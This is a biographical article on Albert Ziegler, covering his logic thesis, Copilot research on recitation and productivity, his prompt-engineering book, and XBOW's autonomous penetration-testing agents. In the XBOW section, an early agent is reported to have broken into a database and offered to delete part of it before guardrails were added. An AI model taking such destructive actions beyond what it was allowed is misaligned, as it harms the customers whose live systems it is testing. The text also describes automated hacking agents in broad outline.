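# Albert Ziegler: from mathematical logic and GitHub Copilot to head of AI at XBOW

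## How did a mathematician come to work on GitHub Copilot?

Albert Ziegler is a machine learning engineer who trained as a mathematician and helped create GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, launched Copilot in June 2021. Ziegler very probably wrote the 2014 Leeds thesis in mathematical logic that carries his name. By July 2018 he was at Semmle, which made tools for analysing source code. GitHub bought Semmle in 2019, and Ziegler was at GitHub that year. He worked on Copilot there from its beginnings in 2020 and published studies of it in 2021 and 2022. He later wrote a book on prompt engineering with John Berryman, who had also worked on Copilot, and became head of AI at XBOW, whose software looks for exploitable flaws in other people's systems.

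Ziegler's work on Copilot was about large language models (LLMs) and prompts. An LLM is trained on large amounts of text and code and produces its output piece by piece. A prompt is the text someone gives the model, which it continues or answers. At XBOW, Ziegler went on to work on agents and penetration tests. An agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop, carries out the actions the model outputs and feeds the results back to it. A penetration test, or pentest, is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find flaws that need fixing.

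### From set theory to source code

Ziegler wrote *Large sets in constructive set theory* (2014) under the logician Michael Rathjen. Constructive set theory does without the law of the excluded middle, the principle that either a statement or its negation must be true. So a mathematician working in it can't show that something exists merely by refuting the claim that it doesn't. Large sets are the constructive counterpart of large cardinals in ordinary set theory, which are infinite collections so big and self-contained that the usual axioms can't prove they exist, and anyone who wants one has to assume it. In ordinary set theory, assuming more of them makes the theory stronger. Ziegler showed that the constructive case is different for one kind of large set, the inaccessible sets. Assuming only one, he could build a model of constructive set theory that contains an endless supply of them.

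It is an inference, based on the matching name, subject and dates, that this author is the Copilot engineer. Bookswagon's *Albert Ziegler*, a bookseller's author page, says the engineer has a PhD in mathematics. The summary of a podcast interview, Humans of AI's *The Evolution of AI in Software Development with Albert Ziegler*, also mentions a move from mathematics to AI. Neither source mentions Leeds, but nothing contradicts the match.

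His work in the three and a half years after the thesis is undocumented. The next record is a Semmle paper from a July 2018 workshop in Oxford, *Measuring software development productivity*, by Hélie, Wright and Ziegler. They wanted to measure how much programmers produce, but conceded at the outset that few people like the idea of being tracked this way and that employers could abuse the numbers. Lines of code are a bad measure because renaming a variable everywhere changes hundreds of lines but takes a minute. Hours worked would be better, but nobody records them. Projects do record the time of each commit, or saved change, but two commits three days apart tell you little about the hours worked between them, because the programmer spent some of that time asleep.

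Wright and Ziegler (2019) set out the full solution in *The standard coder*, using about 500,000 commits by 20,000 developers. They first trained a model for each developer to estimate, from the rhythm of their commits, whether the person was coding in any given minute. Someone who never commits on Sundays, for example, was probably not coding on a Sunday. Adding up these estimates gave the coding time between commits. They then trained a second model to predict how long a typical developer would take over a given kind of change. Across 108 Java projects, the average size of a change, measured by this predicted time, correlated at 0.80 with the time spent on it, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was only 0.25 when size was measured by the number of new lines. For individual changes the advantage was smaller, at 0.39 against 0.19.

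A weakness of these figures is that the "time spent" is itself mostly the first model's estimate. Wright and Ziegler had no record of anyone's true coding hours, so they tested that model on simulated developers instead. Still, the project produced a few results that programmers will recognise, such as that deleting old code takes almost no effort compared with writing new code. Wright and Ziegler, who wrote *Coding output* (2021), are also the inventors on a US patent that Microsoft owns.

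The Humans of AI interview also touched on his research into "data drift". This most likely refers to *Unsupervised Recalibration* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2019), which covers what to do when a trained model is used on data with a different make-up from its training set. Suppose a spam filter catches 90% of spam and wrongly flags 10% of honest mail. If half its training mail was spam, it should flag half of any similar mix, but in a new mailbox it flags only 18%. If its error rates haven't changed, the true share of spam *s* must satisfy 0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) = 0.18, which gives *s* = 10% without anyone labelling a message. Using the filter's count directly would have put spam at 18%, making the new mailbox look more like the training data than it is. Ziegler and Czyż developed a general method for such corrections that needs only the model's predictions on the new data.

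That paper also helps to date his arrival at GitHub. In March 2019 his address was Semmle, Blue Boar Court, Oxford. The recalibration paper gives the same building but names GitHub as his employer. Semmle had grown out of the research of Oege de Moor, an Oxford computer scientist. GitHub bought it in 2019 for an estimated $400 million or more, according to a case study for the REF, the British assessment of university research. So Ziegler almost certainly came to GitHub with the purchase. De Moor, who later founded XBOW, came too.

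### GitHub Next and the start of Copilot

De Moor later led GitHub Next, and Ziegler joined him there. According to Syntax's *Supper Club × Matt Rothenberg and Idan Gazit on Github Next*, a podcast with two members of the group, it began as the Office of the CTO, and its job was to explore long-term bets that ordinary engineering teams avoid as too risky. These bets included software that writes code. In *Lessons Learned From Building GitHub Copilot(s)*, Aftandilian (2024), a researcher in the group, described it as a research and advanced development team that created the original Copilot with OpenAI and had "also tried a bunch of stuff" that failed.

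Ziegler gave his account of Copilot's origins in *Inside GitHub*, a set of interviews with its developers (GitHub, 2023). Every six months or so, he recalled, someone in a meeting would ask whether they should think about general code generation, and the answer was always that the models weren't good enough. In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3 and gave GitHub access. The team collected small self-contained programming problems from colleagues and tried the model on them. It solved about half at first, but the figure soon rose above 90%, and the test was no longer useful.

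The first product idea was a chatbot: a developer asks a question and gets back code that runs. They built a prototype and then tried putting the model inside the editor instead, where it could propose a continuation of whatever the programmer was typing. After that, Ziegler said, everyone forgot about the question-and-answer version. (Chat came back to Copilot in 2023, after ChatGPT.)

Others at GitHub remember Copilot's origins differently. In a talk, *The AI Evolution*, Rodriguez (2023), then the executive in charge of Copilot, traced it to a paper that circulated inside the company in August 2020, "An Automated AI Programmer: Fact or Fiction?" He named "Oege" and "Albert" among its several authors. He also recalled a false start that Ziegler doesn't mention, an attempt to build the tool into pull requests, the pages where developers propose and review changes. In *Copilots Everywhere*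 (Dohmke and Yan, 2024), GitHub's then chief executive remembered a video call during the 2020 lockdown, with de Moor (he thought) at the keyboard and colleagues dictating requests to the model. He didn't mention Ziegler when describing the call.

Published biographies differ in how they describe Ziegler's role in Copilot. According to Bookswagon, he was "part of the trio that conceived and implemented GitHub Copilot", but the other two go unnamed. Porchlight Books' *Albert Ziegler*, a more recent author page, calls him the "founding engineer" who designed Copilot's prompt engineering system. Both descriptions could be true, but other people are given similar titles. *What's Beyond GitHub Copilot?*, a podcast page, introduces Alex Graveley as Copilot's principal engineer and chief architect, and Silicon Valletta's *Innovator and Entrepreneur* calls de Moor Copilot's creator. De Moor and Graveley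 may be the other two members of the trio, but that is a guess.

Biographies of this sort are written to promote their subjects, so a colleague's testimony about a particular piece of work is better evidence. Johan Rosenkilde, another GitHub Next researcher, told GitHub that the idea of letting Copilot draw on a user's other files had been around since the start. He said it never got beyond talk and a draft until Ziegler built a component that searched the other open files for text resembling the code around the cursor. Rosenkilde called the effect on how often users accepted suggestions "a huge boost". Together with the August 2020 paper, his account makes it safe to call Ziegler one of Copilot's creators and to credit him with a specific contribution to how it assembled its prompts. No one's testimony supports calling him its sole creator.

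### How often did Copilot repeat its training code?

Copilot's model was trained on billions of lines of public code, which raised the worry that it might give programmers somebody else's code word for word. In *Research recitation*, Ziegler investigated this using Copilot's internal trial, in which nearly 300 employees had used the tool for their daily work. GitHub (2021) published the study on its blog.

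He took the 453,780 Python suggestions made up to 7 May 2021, which were spread over 396 "user weeks" (one person using Copilot on Python in one calendar week). A filter then kept only those that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training code, or roughly six lines at an average of about ten words per line. Brackets and punctuation marks counted as words, but spacing didn't. The run could include text the user had already typed.

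The filter left 473 suggestions, which Ziegler sorted by hand. After removing near-duplicates, he had 185. He then set aside 144 that didn't fit his idea of quotation, such as long repetitive sequences, lists like the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, and code so conventional that there is hardly another way to write it. That left 41 recitations, or about one every ten user weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks.

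Each of the 41 recited passages occurred in at least ten different files of the training code, and 35 of them occurred in more than a hundred. One was the text of the GNU General Public License, a standard software licence, which occurred more than 700,000 times. Copilot had suggested it as the start of an empty file. Recitation mostly happened near the top of a file, where the model had little context.

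People soon quoted the study in the argument over copyright. TechnoLlama's *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright?* put the rate of copying at 0.1%, which matches the 473 suggestions that passed the filter. Ziegler counted 41 of those as recitations, or about one suggestion in 11,000, which is less than a tenth of the quoted rate.

The right number depends on what you count as copying. If you count conventional code and exclude only the duplicates, the rate is about one case every two user weeks. Ziegler expected disagreement. He had other developers help with the labelling (they flagged doubts in 34 cases) and released the matching snippets so that anyone could sort them again. The filter also ignores short quotations, and he acknowledged that it would miss some copying with an obvious source. He proposed building the filter into Copilot so that programmers would know when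 a suggestion was a quotation and could credit the source or drop it.

### Does accepting suggestions mean getting more done?

A year later Ziegler came back to the question from his Semmle days, how to read a programmer's productivity off the traces they leave. This time the programmers had Copilot, and he and his colleagues simply asked them. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, emailed 17,420 users of the free preview. They received 2,047 answers that they could match to four weeks of usage data. (Their introduction gives 2,631 responses; the difference is presumably the answers they couldn't match.)

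The survey had twelve statements, including "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot" and others about frustration, learning and mental effort. Respondents rated each from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), and each person's average became their productivity score. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) later counted 84% of respondents as positive.

To measure usage, the team counted how many suggestions Copilot showed and how many the user accepted, then checked the accepted ones after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes. The average user saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504. Ten minutes later, fewer than half of those were untouched, though about three quarters had changed little or not at all. The team expected survival to matter, because a user who accepts a suggestion and then has to delete it wastes time both reading and removing it.

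| Usage measurement | Correlation with productivity score |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (accepted suggestions as a share of those shown) | 0.24 |
| Accepted suggestions per active hour | 0.21 |
| Suggestions accepted and unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of those shown | 0.21 |
| Suggestions accepted and unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of those shown | 0.17 |
| Accepted characters per active hour | 0.16 |
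| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after 30 seconds | 0.06 |
| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after 10 minutes | 0.00 |
| Total suggestions shown | 0.01 |

The plain acceptance rate correlated most strongly with how productive people felt, while whether accepted code survived was almost unrelated to it. This surprised Ziegler and his colleagues, but they decided it made sense. They argued that coding is more than typing, and that a rough draft to tinker with can help more than a perfect but obvious line. A less flattering explanation is that people who like Copilot may both accept more suggestions and rate it more highly. The data can't separate the two explanations because the study measured only correlation, as Ziegler and his colleagues stressed. The correlation was also weak, at 0.24, which means that the acceptance rate accounts for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation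 in people's scores.

The acceptance rate also changes for reasons unrelated to the quality of the suggestions. American users accepted 23.5% of them at weekends and 21.2% during working hours. The team modelled this and found that the hour itself hardly mattered, but that people accepted fewer suggestions when they coded outside their own usual times. A company that targeted the rate could also inflate it easily. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other would probably raise the rate while helping nobody. They recommended using it to compare small changes to a model, but advised against making it the only criterion.

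All of this concerns *perceived* productivity. Nobody in the study timed a task or checked the finished code. The respondents had volunteered for a preview and agreed to receive email from GitHub, and about one in eight of those asked chose to answer, so enthusiasts were probably over-represented. Programmers can also feel faster without being faster. The paper cites a comparison with 25 participants in which programmers liked Copilot but were not measurably faster with it.

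Two other studies from those years measured the work itself. A Google team led by Tabachnyk, whose results Sandoval and colleagues summarise, followed more than 10,000 developers and found that a code-completion model shortened their coding iterations by 6%. Sandoval and colleagues ran a randomised trial, so enthusiasm for the tool did not determine who got it. They set students an assignment in C and gave half of them suggestions from an OpenAI model of the Copilot family. The assisted students wrote code that worked better, and their rate of critical security bugs was at most 10% higher than the others'. Only 58 of the 105 students who signed up produced code to analyse, so there was still some self-selection. These results are for the models of 2022, which completed a few lines at a time, and are a poor guide to what coding agents do for a programmer now.

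Ziegler's last documented projects at GitHub, which Bookswagon lists as Copilot Radar and AI for Pull Requests, went beyond code completion. GitHub (2023) described the pull request work in a December account of its experiments with language models, and named him among seven people given early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked to find uses for it on the GitHub website. They prototyped review suggestions, test generation and automatic summaries of pull requests, but dropped everything except the summaries as the March deadline approached. In the same year he gave the keynote at NLBSE, a workshop on natural language in software engineering. Judging by the title listed in Researchr's *Albert Ziegler*, he spoke about where the use of large language models was heading and how to get the most out of them.

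## What did he and John Berryman teach about prompting language models?

Ziegler wrote about what he had learned from Copilot in a book with John Berryman, a colleague from the project. *Prompt Engineering for LLMs* (Berryman and Ziegler, 2024) explains how to build software around a language model, and especially how that software should assemble the text it sends to the model. They call this work prompt engineering, which means choosing, ordering and wording what goes into a prompt so that the model does a task well.

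Berryman began as an aerospace engineer and then spent most of his career on search engines, for the US Patent Office, the ticketing company Eventbrite and finally GitHub. In a podcast interview, How AI Is Built's *RAG As Two Things*, he recalled moving to GitHub's data science team, finding that the job was mostly PowerPoint and database queries, and taking an opening on Copilot without really knowing what a large language model was. His work on search prepared him well, because a prompt engineer also has to find relevant material and rank it. He later founded Arcturus Labs, a consultancy for companies that build on language models.

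How the two came to write together is undocumented. Their earliest known joint work is GitHub's *A developer's guide to prompt engineering and LLMs*, published in July 2023, sixteen months before their book. The article carries Berryman's biography, and GitHub lists it on Ziegler's author page. In *Prompt Engineering*, a set of slides from when they were writing the book, Berryman noted that he had sworn after his first book never to write another.

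### How Copilot put a prompt together

A language model can only use text that fits in its context window, which has to hold both the prompt and the model's answer. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Berryman recalled that early Copilot models had windows as small as 2,000 tokens. About a fifth of the time, the file the programmer was working on was too long to fit, even without the rest of the project.

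OpenAI had also trained the models on finished files, while a programmer's file is usually half-written and often won't run. Programmers also jump around a file as they write. Calling a function that hasn't been imported would be an error in a finished file, but a programmer may welcome the suggestion and go back up to add the import. In *Crafting Code Suggestions using Large Language Models*, a talk about Copilot, Ziegler discussed reordering the content and turning a whole codebase into one linear text as remedies.

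The GitHub article explains how Copilot's prompt system worked in 2023. Copilot first gathered whatever the editor could supply quickly: the text around the cursor, the programming language, the file name and the contents of up to 20 recently used tabs. Speed mattered because a suggestion is useless once the programmer has typed past it. GitHub roughly estimated that every extra 10 milliseconds cut the chance of a suggestion arriving in time by one percent.

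Open tabs are a good place to look for relevant code. Suppose a programmer has written a general class called DataReader and a version for one file type, CsvReader, and is now starting on SqlReader. They will probably keep the first two files open to copy the pattern, which the model can use too.

Copilot then cut the other files into overlapping snippets of at most 60 lines and scored each for its resemblance to the current code. The score was the Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If the items are words, and the current code has 30 distinct words, a snippet has 40 and they share 20, the score is 20/50, or 0.4. This is very fast to compute, but comparing words gives a low score to a snippet that does the same job under different names.

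The model accepted only a single document, so the extra material had to look like a normal part of a code file. Copilot put the file's path in a comment at the top and added the snippets as commented-out code, introduced by a line such as "compare this snippet from utils/concatenate.py". Programmers often leave example code in comments, so the training data contained plenty of it.

About 95% of the time, Copilot had more material than would fit in the prompt. It gave each piece a priority and a place in the final document, then deleted the lowest-priority pieces one at a time until the rest fitted. The following example uses invented numbers and a prompt limit of 1,000 tokens.

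| Piece | Tokens | Priority | Place in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code just above the cursor | 500 | 1 | 5 |
| File path | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Snippet from CsvReader | 350 | 3 | 4 |
| Snippet from DataReader | 250 | 4 | 3 |
| Snippet from a settings file | 120 | 5 | 2 |

The pieces add up to 1,230 tokens. Deleting the settings snippet leaves 1,110, which is still too many, and also deleting the DataReader snippet leaves 860. The program then sorts the remaining pieces by position, so the prompt is the file path, then the CsvReader snippet, then the code above the cursor.

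This method is quick but can waste space. The settings snippet would have fitted into the 140 spare tokens, but the program had already removed it. The book also describes the reverse method, which starts with an empty prompt and adds the most important pieces first. If a program using that method skipped the DataReader snippet as too long and continued down the list, it would keep the settings snippet and use 980 tokens. That isn't necessarily better, since irrelevant material makes a model less accurate.

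The last step was to trim the output. Left alone, the model would keep writing until it predicted the end of the file, so Copilot usually stopped it at the first line break. If the programmer had just started an empty function or if-branch, Copilot let the model continue until that block looked complete.

### Staying on the path

The book's main argument is that a language model continues documents. A prompt should therefore look like the start of a document whose natural continuation is the answer you want.

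The GitHub article illustrates this with Dave, who has broken his Wi-Fi box on the day of the World Cup final and phones his internet provider's automated helpline. If the helpline sends the model only Dave's complaint, the model may continue the story by having Dave decide to ask his brother if they can watch the game together. So the helpline's program adds a heading that presents the text as a support call with Julia, an IT expert, and ends the prompt where Julia is about to speak, which makes good advice the most likely continuation. The program can also search the provider's records for help with similar faults and paste in a page as a document that Julia pulls out of her briefcase.

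Ziegler coined the name "Little Red Riding Hood principle" for the advice that a prompt should stay on the path, meaning it should resemble the kind of text the model learned from. For example, someone who wants a model to analyse a company's finances should lay out the figures like an official financial report.

He also looked for ways to measure how well a prompt was working. Prompts often include a few worked examples of the task. To judge how many were enough, according to Berryman, Ziegler tracked the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of each new example. They rose at first, as the pattern became more predictable, and then levelled off, which suggested that more examples would add little. He also found that low probabilities for the first five or ten tokens of an answer could mean the model was making something up. Berryman gave no error rates for either method, and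 a predictable example doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

The argument about documents fits Copilot's original models better than today's. The original models only continued text, so they might follow a bare question with another question. Developers have since trained chat models to follow requests, so a plain instruction usually works. Strick van Linschoten (2025), in *Final notes on ‘Prompt Engineering for LLMs’*, recommended the book but found its emphasis on completion models "occasionally confusing".

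Berryman disliked chat models at first because they forced every task into a conversation, but he soon changed his mind. Some of the old prompting tricks are now much less useful. For instance, programmers used to get a one-word answer by writing the start of the model's reply and stopping where a yes or no had to come next. By the time of the interview, Berryman thought models had become reliable at producing output in a required format.

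Familiar formats still help with the material inside a prompt, though. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reported an experiment in which Claude models worked with database descriptions written either in YAML, an established format, or in TOON, a newer one meant to save tokens. With 500 tables, the models used 138% more tokens on the TOON version. With 10,000 tables, they used 740% more, because the syntax was too unfamiliar for them to narrow down their searches.

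### Longer prompts and agents

The 2,000-token limit no longer applies. Berryman said in the How AI Is Built interview that overfilling a prompt used to be "game over", but that he now had 100,000 tokens to work with. He still advised against filling them, because long prompts are slower, cost more and obscure the important parts. In their book, Berryman and Ziegler write that text near the end of a prompt has the most influence and that the model tends to miss what is in the middle, which they call the "valley of meh". They recommend stating the task at the start and again at the end.

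More recent writers agree that space isn't the only problem. In *context engineering* (2026), an assessment from April, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks warns that dumping raw data into a large context window leads to "context rot" and worse reasoning. So ranking the material is still worthwhile, even when all of it would fit.

The work of prompting language models has changed less than its name. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a shift from finding the right words to deciding what the model's context should contain. Vishnyakova (2026), in *Context Engineering*, likewise calls prompt engineering necessary but insufficient for agents. Both use "prompt engineering" to mean writing good instructions, but Berryman and Ziegler used it much more broadly. Strick van Linschoten (2025), in *Starting to read Prompt Engineering for LLMs*, noted that they treat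 it as part of the whole life cycle of an application. Copilot's search through open tabs, for example, was context engineering before the term caught on.

*Conversational Agency*, the eighth chapter of the O'Reilly book, defines agency as the ability to complete tasks and achieve goals in a self-directed way. A conversational agent is a chat assistant that can also look things up and act in the outside world through tools, which are functions that the program makes available to the model. In Berryman's thermostat example, a user asks for the room to be two degrees warmer. The model outputs a request to read the temperature, and the program carries it out and adds the result, 70°F, to the prompt. The model then outputs a request to set the thermostat to 72°F. Berryman advises offering few tools, giving them plain names and simple inputs, and sending error messages back to the model when it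 could correct the mistake.

For bigger jobs, the book recommends workflows, which divide a task into smaller ones. Berryman had worked with a startup that checked whether companies were following their own anti-fraud rules. A model couldn't do this in one go, so the team split the task into reading the rule, finding documents that might contain evidence, extracting the evidence and writing the report. When something went wrong, they could see which step had failed.

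Berryman said in the same interview that he didn't yet trust models to work on their own, and that a person should stay involved. This advice has dated quickly. Vishnyakova describes a shift in AI systems from chatbots to autonomous agents that work through many steps, and Ziegler builds agents at XBOW.

An agent can also find the context it needs, whereas Copilot's program picked the snippets before the model produced anything. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching for relevant text and adding it to the prompt, usually with a separate search system. In *Roaming RAG*, Berryman proposes replacing that system with an agent that navigates a collection of documents as a person would, by reading the table of contents. A fixed rule like "look at the last 20 tabs" suited a tool that had to answer in a fraction of a second, but it makes less sense for such an agent.

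### Testing a prompt

In *Evaluating LLM Applications*, the tenth chapter of their O'Reilly book, Berryman and Ziegler recall that the first code anyone wrote for Copilot was the code to evaluate it. With it, the team could check whether each later change had helped, hurt or made no difference.

They divide testing into offline tests, which need no live users, and online tests. The simplest offline test is an example suite, a collection of at least 10 to 20 inputs that the developer runs through the application after every change. The examples can come from the project itself, from users or from a language model. If a model writes them, a different one should do the task and the grading, to avoid bias.

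A language model's output is easy to grade when there is one right answer or when it is code that either runs or doesn't. For free text, which is harder, the book offers the SOMA assessment, in which a language model answers specific questions about several aspects of the output, each on an ordered scale such as 1 to 5. "Is this a good summary?" is too vague. "Is it the right length?" is also a poor question because a low score could mean too long or too short, so it's better to ask about each separately. The prompt should give the criteria before the text and present the text as someone else's work, not the model's own. People should check a sample of the grades.

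Online tests use real people. In an A/B test, some users get the old version, others get the new one, and the developer compares the results. The book lists five things to measure, from the most to the least straightforward: direct feedback, whether the output works, whether users accept it, whether it benefits them, and incidental measurements such as response time. Copilot's acceptance rate, the third of these, is much easier to collect than evidence of a benefit, but the survey of Copilot users showed that it is a weak substitute.

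GitHub's choice of model shows why online tests are worth the effort. GitHub gave developers two models to try, and they kept more suggestions from the much faster one. An offline test of accuracy alone could easily have favoured the slower model.

This part of the book has held up best. Commey (2026), in *When “Better” Prompts Hurt*, recommends a very similar routine: define success, test for it, diagnose the failures, fix them and repeat. He starts with a minimal set of tests for any application and adds more for applications that retrieve documents or use tools. Berryman himself starts even more simply, by reading the outputs and writing down what goes wrong with pencil and paper. He automates the checks only once he can see a pattern.

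## What does he do as head of AI at XBOW?

XBOW sells automated penetration tests. A customer points the system at a website, and XBOW's agents test it without human guidance. Most of what Ziegler has published at XBOW is about which language models the agents should use and how to combine them.

### From Oxford to XBOW

XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, finished his doctorate at Oxford in 1992 and became a tutor at Magdalen College the next year. According to Magdalen College's *Professor Oege de Moor*, he studied the mathematics of algorithm design before moving to programming tools. A sabbatical at Microsoft got him interested in why bugs and security flaws are so hard to find in complex software, according to Dark Reading's *Oege de Moor*. He founded Semmle in December 2006 and gave up his Oxford post in 2015 to run it full-time.

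Semmle's software treated source code as a database that engineers could search with queries. An engineer who found a dangerous mistake could use a query to find every other place it occurred. NASA, an early customer, used the software to help land the Curiosity rover on Mars in 2012. The University of Oxford also mentions large organisations that wanted to see how their outsourced programming teams were performing, which probably explains why Semmle wanted Ziegler's research on productivity. When GitHub bought the company, it had 81 employees in six offices, according to the University of Oxford's *Improving Software Security via Variant Analysis*.

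A query can only point to suspicious code, so somebody still has to show that an attacker could exploit it. At Semmle, the security researchers did this by hand, which de Moor called "kind of embarrassing" in *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, one of his investors. His work on Copilot suggested a way to automate the task. He had given a language model the interview questions he used to ask at Oxford. The model failed them when it had one attempt but solved most of them when it had a hundred or a thousand. De Moor concluded that better models would need fewer attempts. Hacking suits repeated attempts because one success is enough to prove that a flaw exists.

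He founded XBOW in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *AI Security Startup Xbow Now Valued at More Than $1 Billion* (2026). He told Sequoia that a typical penetration test cost about $18,000, so companies bought one or two a year while their software kept changing. XBOW would let them test after every change. It had 13 people when it announced its first results in July 2024, and investors valued it at over $1 billion in March 2026.

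Several of the 13 were old colleagues. In *Sequoia Capital leads $20M seed round in XBOW*, de Moor (2023) named Ziegler, Andy Rice, Aqeel Siddiqui and Johan Rosenkilde as key people from Copilot who were now at XBOW. Rosenkilde is the researcher who credited Ziegler with Copilot's search through open files. Nico Waisman, who leads security at XBOW, had been a researcher at Semmle. Niroshan Rajadurai, who joined later to run sales, had also gone from Semmle to GitHub (Rajadurai, *Empowering Defenders in the Age of AI*).

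The funding post is dated 30 July 2023, but the year is almost certainly a slip for 2024, because the post cites a benchmark score that de Moor (2024) announced in *Introducing XBOW* on 15 July 2024. Ziegler was therefore at XBOW by the end of July 2024. The biography on Bookswagon still places him at GitHub Next and lists his 2023 pull request work among his most recent projects, so he probably moved in the first half of 2024, though no source gives the month.

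His biography for the November 2024 book, which Porchlight Books carries, already lists him as head of AI. XBOW's *Leadership* page gave him the same title in spring 2026, as did *Grok 4.5 Is Powerful. The System Around It Makes It Safe*, a July 2026 post he wrote with his colleague Knorps. XBOW published another model comparison under his name that autumn. There is no sign that he has since left or changed jobs.

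### A coordinator, solvers and validators

XBOW divides a penetration test among many agents. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, compare the coordinator to an experienced manager of a team of testers. It directs the agents as they explore the target, decides which leads deserve attention and keeps track of what the agents have learned.

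Agents called solvers do the detailed work. Each solver gets one part of the target and one type of flaw, and has to demonstrate that the flaw is there. This happens hundreds of times in a single test, according to *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025). A solver's actions are mostly terminal commands and short scripts, and XBOW's program checks each one before running it. Some actions use tools that XBOW built specially, because language models have trouble operating the browsers and other software that human testers use.

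The vetting matters because the target may be a customer's live website. De Moor likened an early version to a brilliant, overeager teenager who breaks into a database and then offers to delete part of it to show off. The company added guardrails to prevent this. It also offers the product only as a cloud service, so that it can make customers prove they own what they want tested.

A model can also report a flaw that doesn't exist, so a validator automatically checks that the exploit is real and can be reproduced before the report goes to a person. De Moor and Ziegler admitted that their validators had wrongly accepted some reports of cross-site scripting, a type of flaw that lets an attacker run code in another person's browser.

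### The benchmark

XBOW first tested its system on 543 exercises that commercial training companies had written for human security professionals. It solved 75% of them. De Moor first thought something must be wrong, since the answers might have been in the models' training data. So the company commissioned 104 new exercises, and the system solved 85% of those. The best of five professional testers got the same score but took 40 hours, compared with 28 minutes for XBOW's system.

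By July 2025 the solver had become so good that the new exercises were of little use, and Ziegler's team had moved on to harder material. They took open-source applications in which XBOW had already found a real flaw and froze each one at the vulnerable version. They could then run any model on the same applications and count how many of the flaws it found. XBOW (2026) reports the result as a miss rate, the share of known flaws that an agent fails to find.

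This is more realistic than a set of exercises, but it includes only flaws that XBOW had already found at least once, perhaps after many attempts. A low miss rate therefore shows that a model finds such flaws reliably, but it is little evidence that the model can find flaws that every model so far has missed. The code is also public, so if someone had published a flaw, a newer model might have been trained on a description of it.

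Each attempt usually ends after 80 actions. Ziegler wrote that solvers sometimes succeed later, but that by then the conversation is full of misunderstandings and false assumptions, and starting a new solver is more efficient.

However, a limit on actions can distort a comparison between models. In *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals*, Ziegler (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and saw that it found noticeably fewer flaws than earlier models in the same number of actions. Its predecessor wrote long scripts that tried several things at once, while Opus 4.7 took one small step at a time. When Ziegler compared them by the amount of text they processed, Opus 4.7 performed better.

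### Two models in one conversation

Ziegler's best-known idea at XBOW came from thinking about what kind of task a solver has. Many agents make steady progress towards a goal, but a solver has to search in many places, follows false leads and needs a few good ideas along the way. Planning everything in advance doesn't work. De Moor and Ziegler describe an agent using the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 that thought for many minutes before sending the website a single request, then wrote an elaborate script in which every address was wrong.

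In spring 2025 the two best models for this task were Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sonnet was better on average, but Gemini was better at some tasks. Ziegler considered a task that needs five good ideas, three that Sonnet produces easily and two that Gemini does. Either model alone might get stuck. So he chose one of the two at random for each step of the same attempt, and called the result a model alloy.

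This works because a chat model has no memory between calls. The program sends it the whole conversation every time, with all earlier replies labelled as the assistant's. Suppose Sonnet gets the first call and asks to fetch a page. The program fetches it and sends the conversation to Gemini, which proposes logging in. If Sonnet gets the next call, it receives both replies under the same label. Nothing in the conversation shows that there are two models, so each one continues the other's work as if it were its own. An attempt also takes no more calls than it would with one model.

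An example with invented numbers shows how much this could help. Suppose each model, in a full attempt, has a 90% chance of finding an idea that suits it and a 20% chance of finding any other. In an alloy, each model gets only half the calls. If every call is equally likely to produce the idea, a model's chance of missing an idea that suits it rises from 10% to 32% (the square root of 0.1), and its chance of missing any other rises from 80% to 89%. The chance that both models miss an idea that suits only one of them is 0.32 × 0.89, or about 28%, so the alloy has about a 72% chance of finding it.

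| Agent | Each of the three Sonnet ideas | Each of the two Gemini ideas | All five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet alone | 90% | 20% | 3% |
| Gemini alone | 20% | 90% | 0.6% |
| Alloy | 72% | 72% | 19% |

But if all five ideas suited Sonnet, Sonnet alone would succeed 59% of the time and the alloy still only 19%. So an alloy should help only if enough tasks need a mixture of ideas.

Ziegler reported that the success rate of XBOW's solver rose from 25% to 40% in spring 2025, and to 55% soon afterwards. Some of this improvement may be due to better models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.0 both came out in the same few months.

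### What two attempts reveal

A fairer test keeps the models the same. You could run Sonnet and Gemini separately and count a task as solved if either succeeds. Ziegler compared this with other ways of using two attempts.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% |
| Sonnet 4.0 | Sonnet 4.0 | 57.5% |
| Sonnet 4.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2% |
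| Alloy of both | Alloy of both | 68.8% |

One attempt with each model was no better than two with Sonnet. The variety did help, because 57.2% is well above 52%, the midpoint between two Gemini attempts and two Sonnet attempts, but only enough to make up for Gemini being the weaker model. The alloy scored 11 points higher than two Sonnet attempts, which is good evidence that the gain comes from combining the models' ideas within one attempt.

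The alloy solved 68.8% of tasks in two attempts, less than the 80% or so it would have solved if each attempt had an independent 55% chance on every task. In that case, both attempts would fail 0.45 × 0.45 = 20% of the time. This comparison assumes that the 55% comes from the same set of tasks as the table, which Ziegler didn't state. It very likely does, as both figures are for the Sonnet and Gemini alloy and he used the same 80-action limit throughout.

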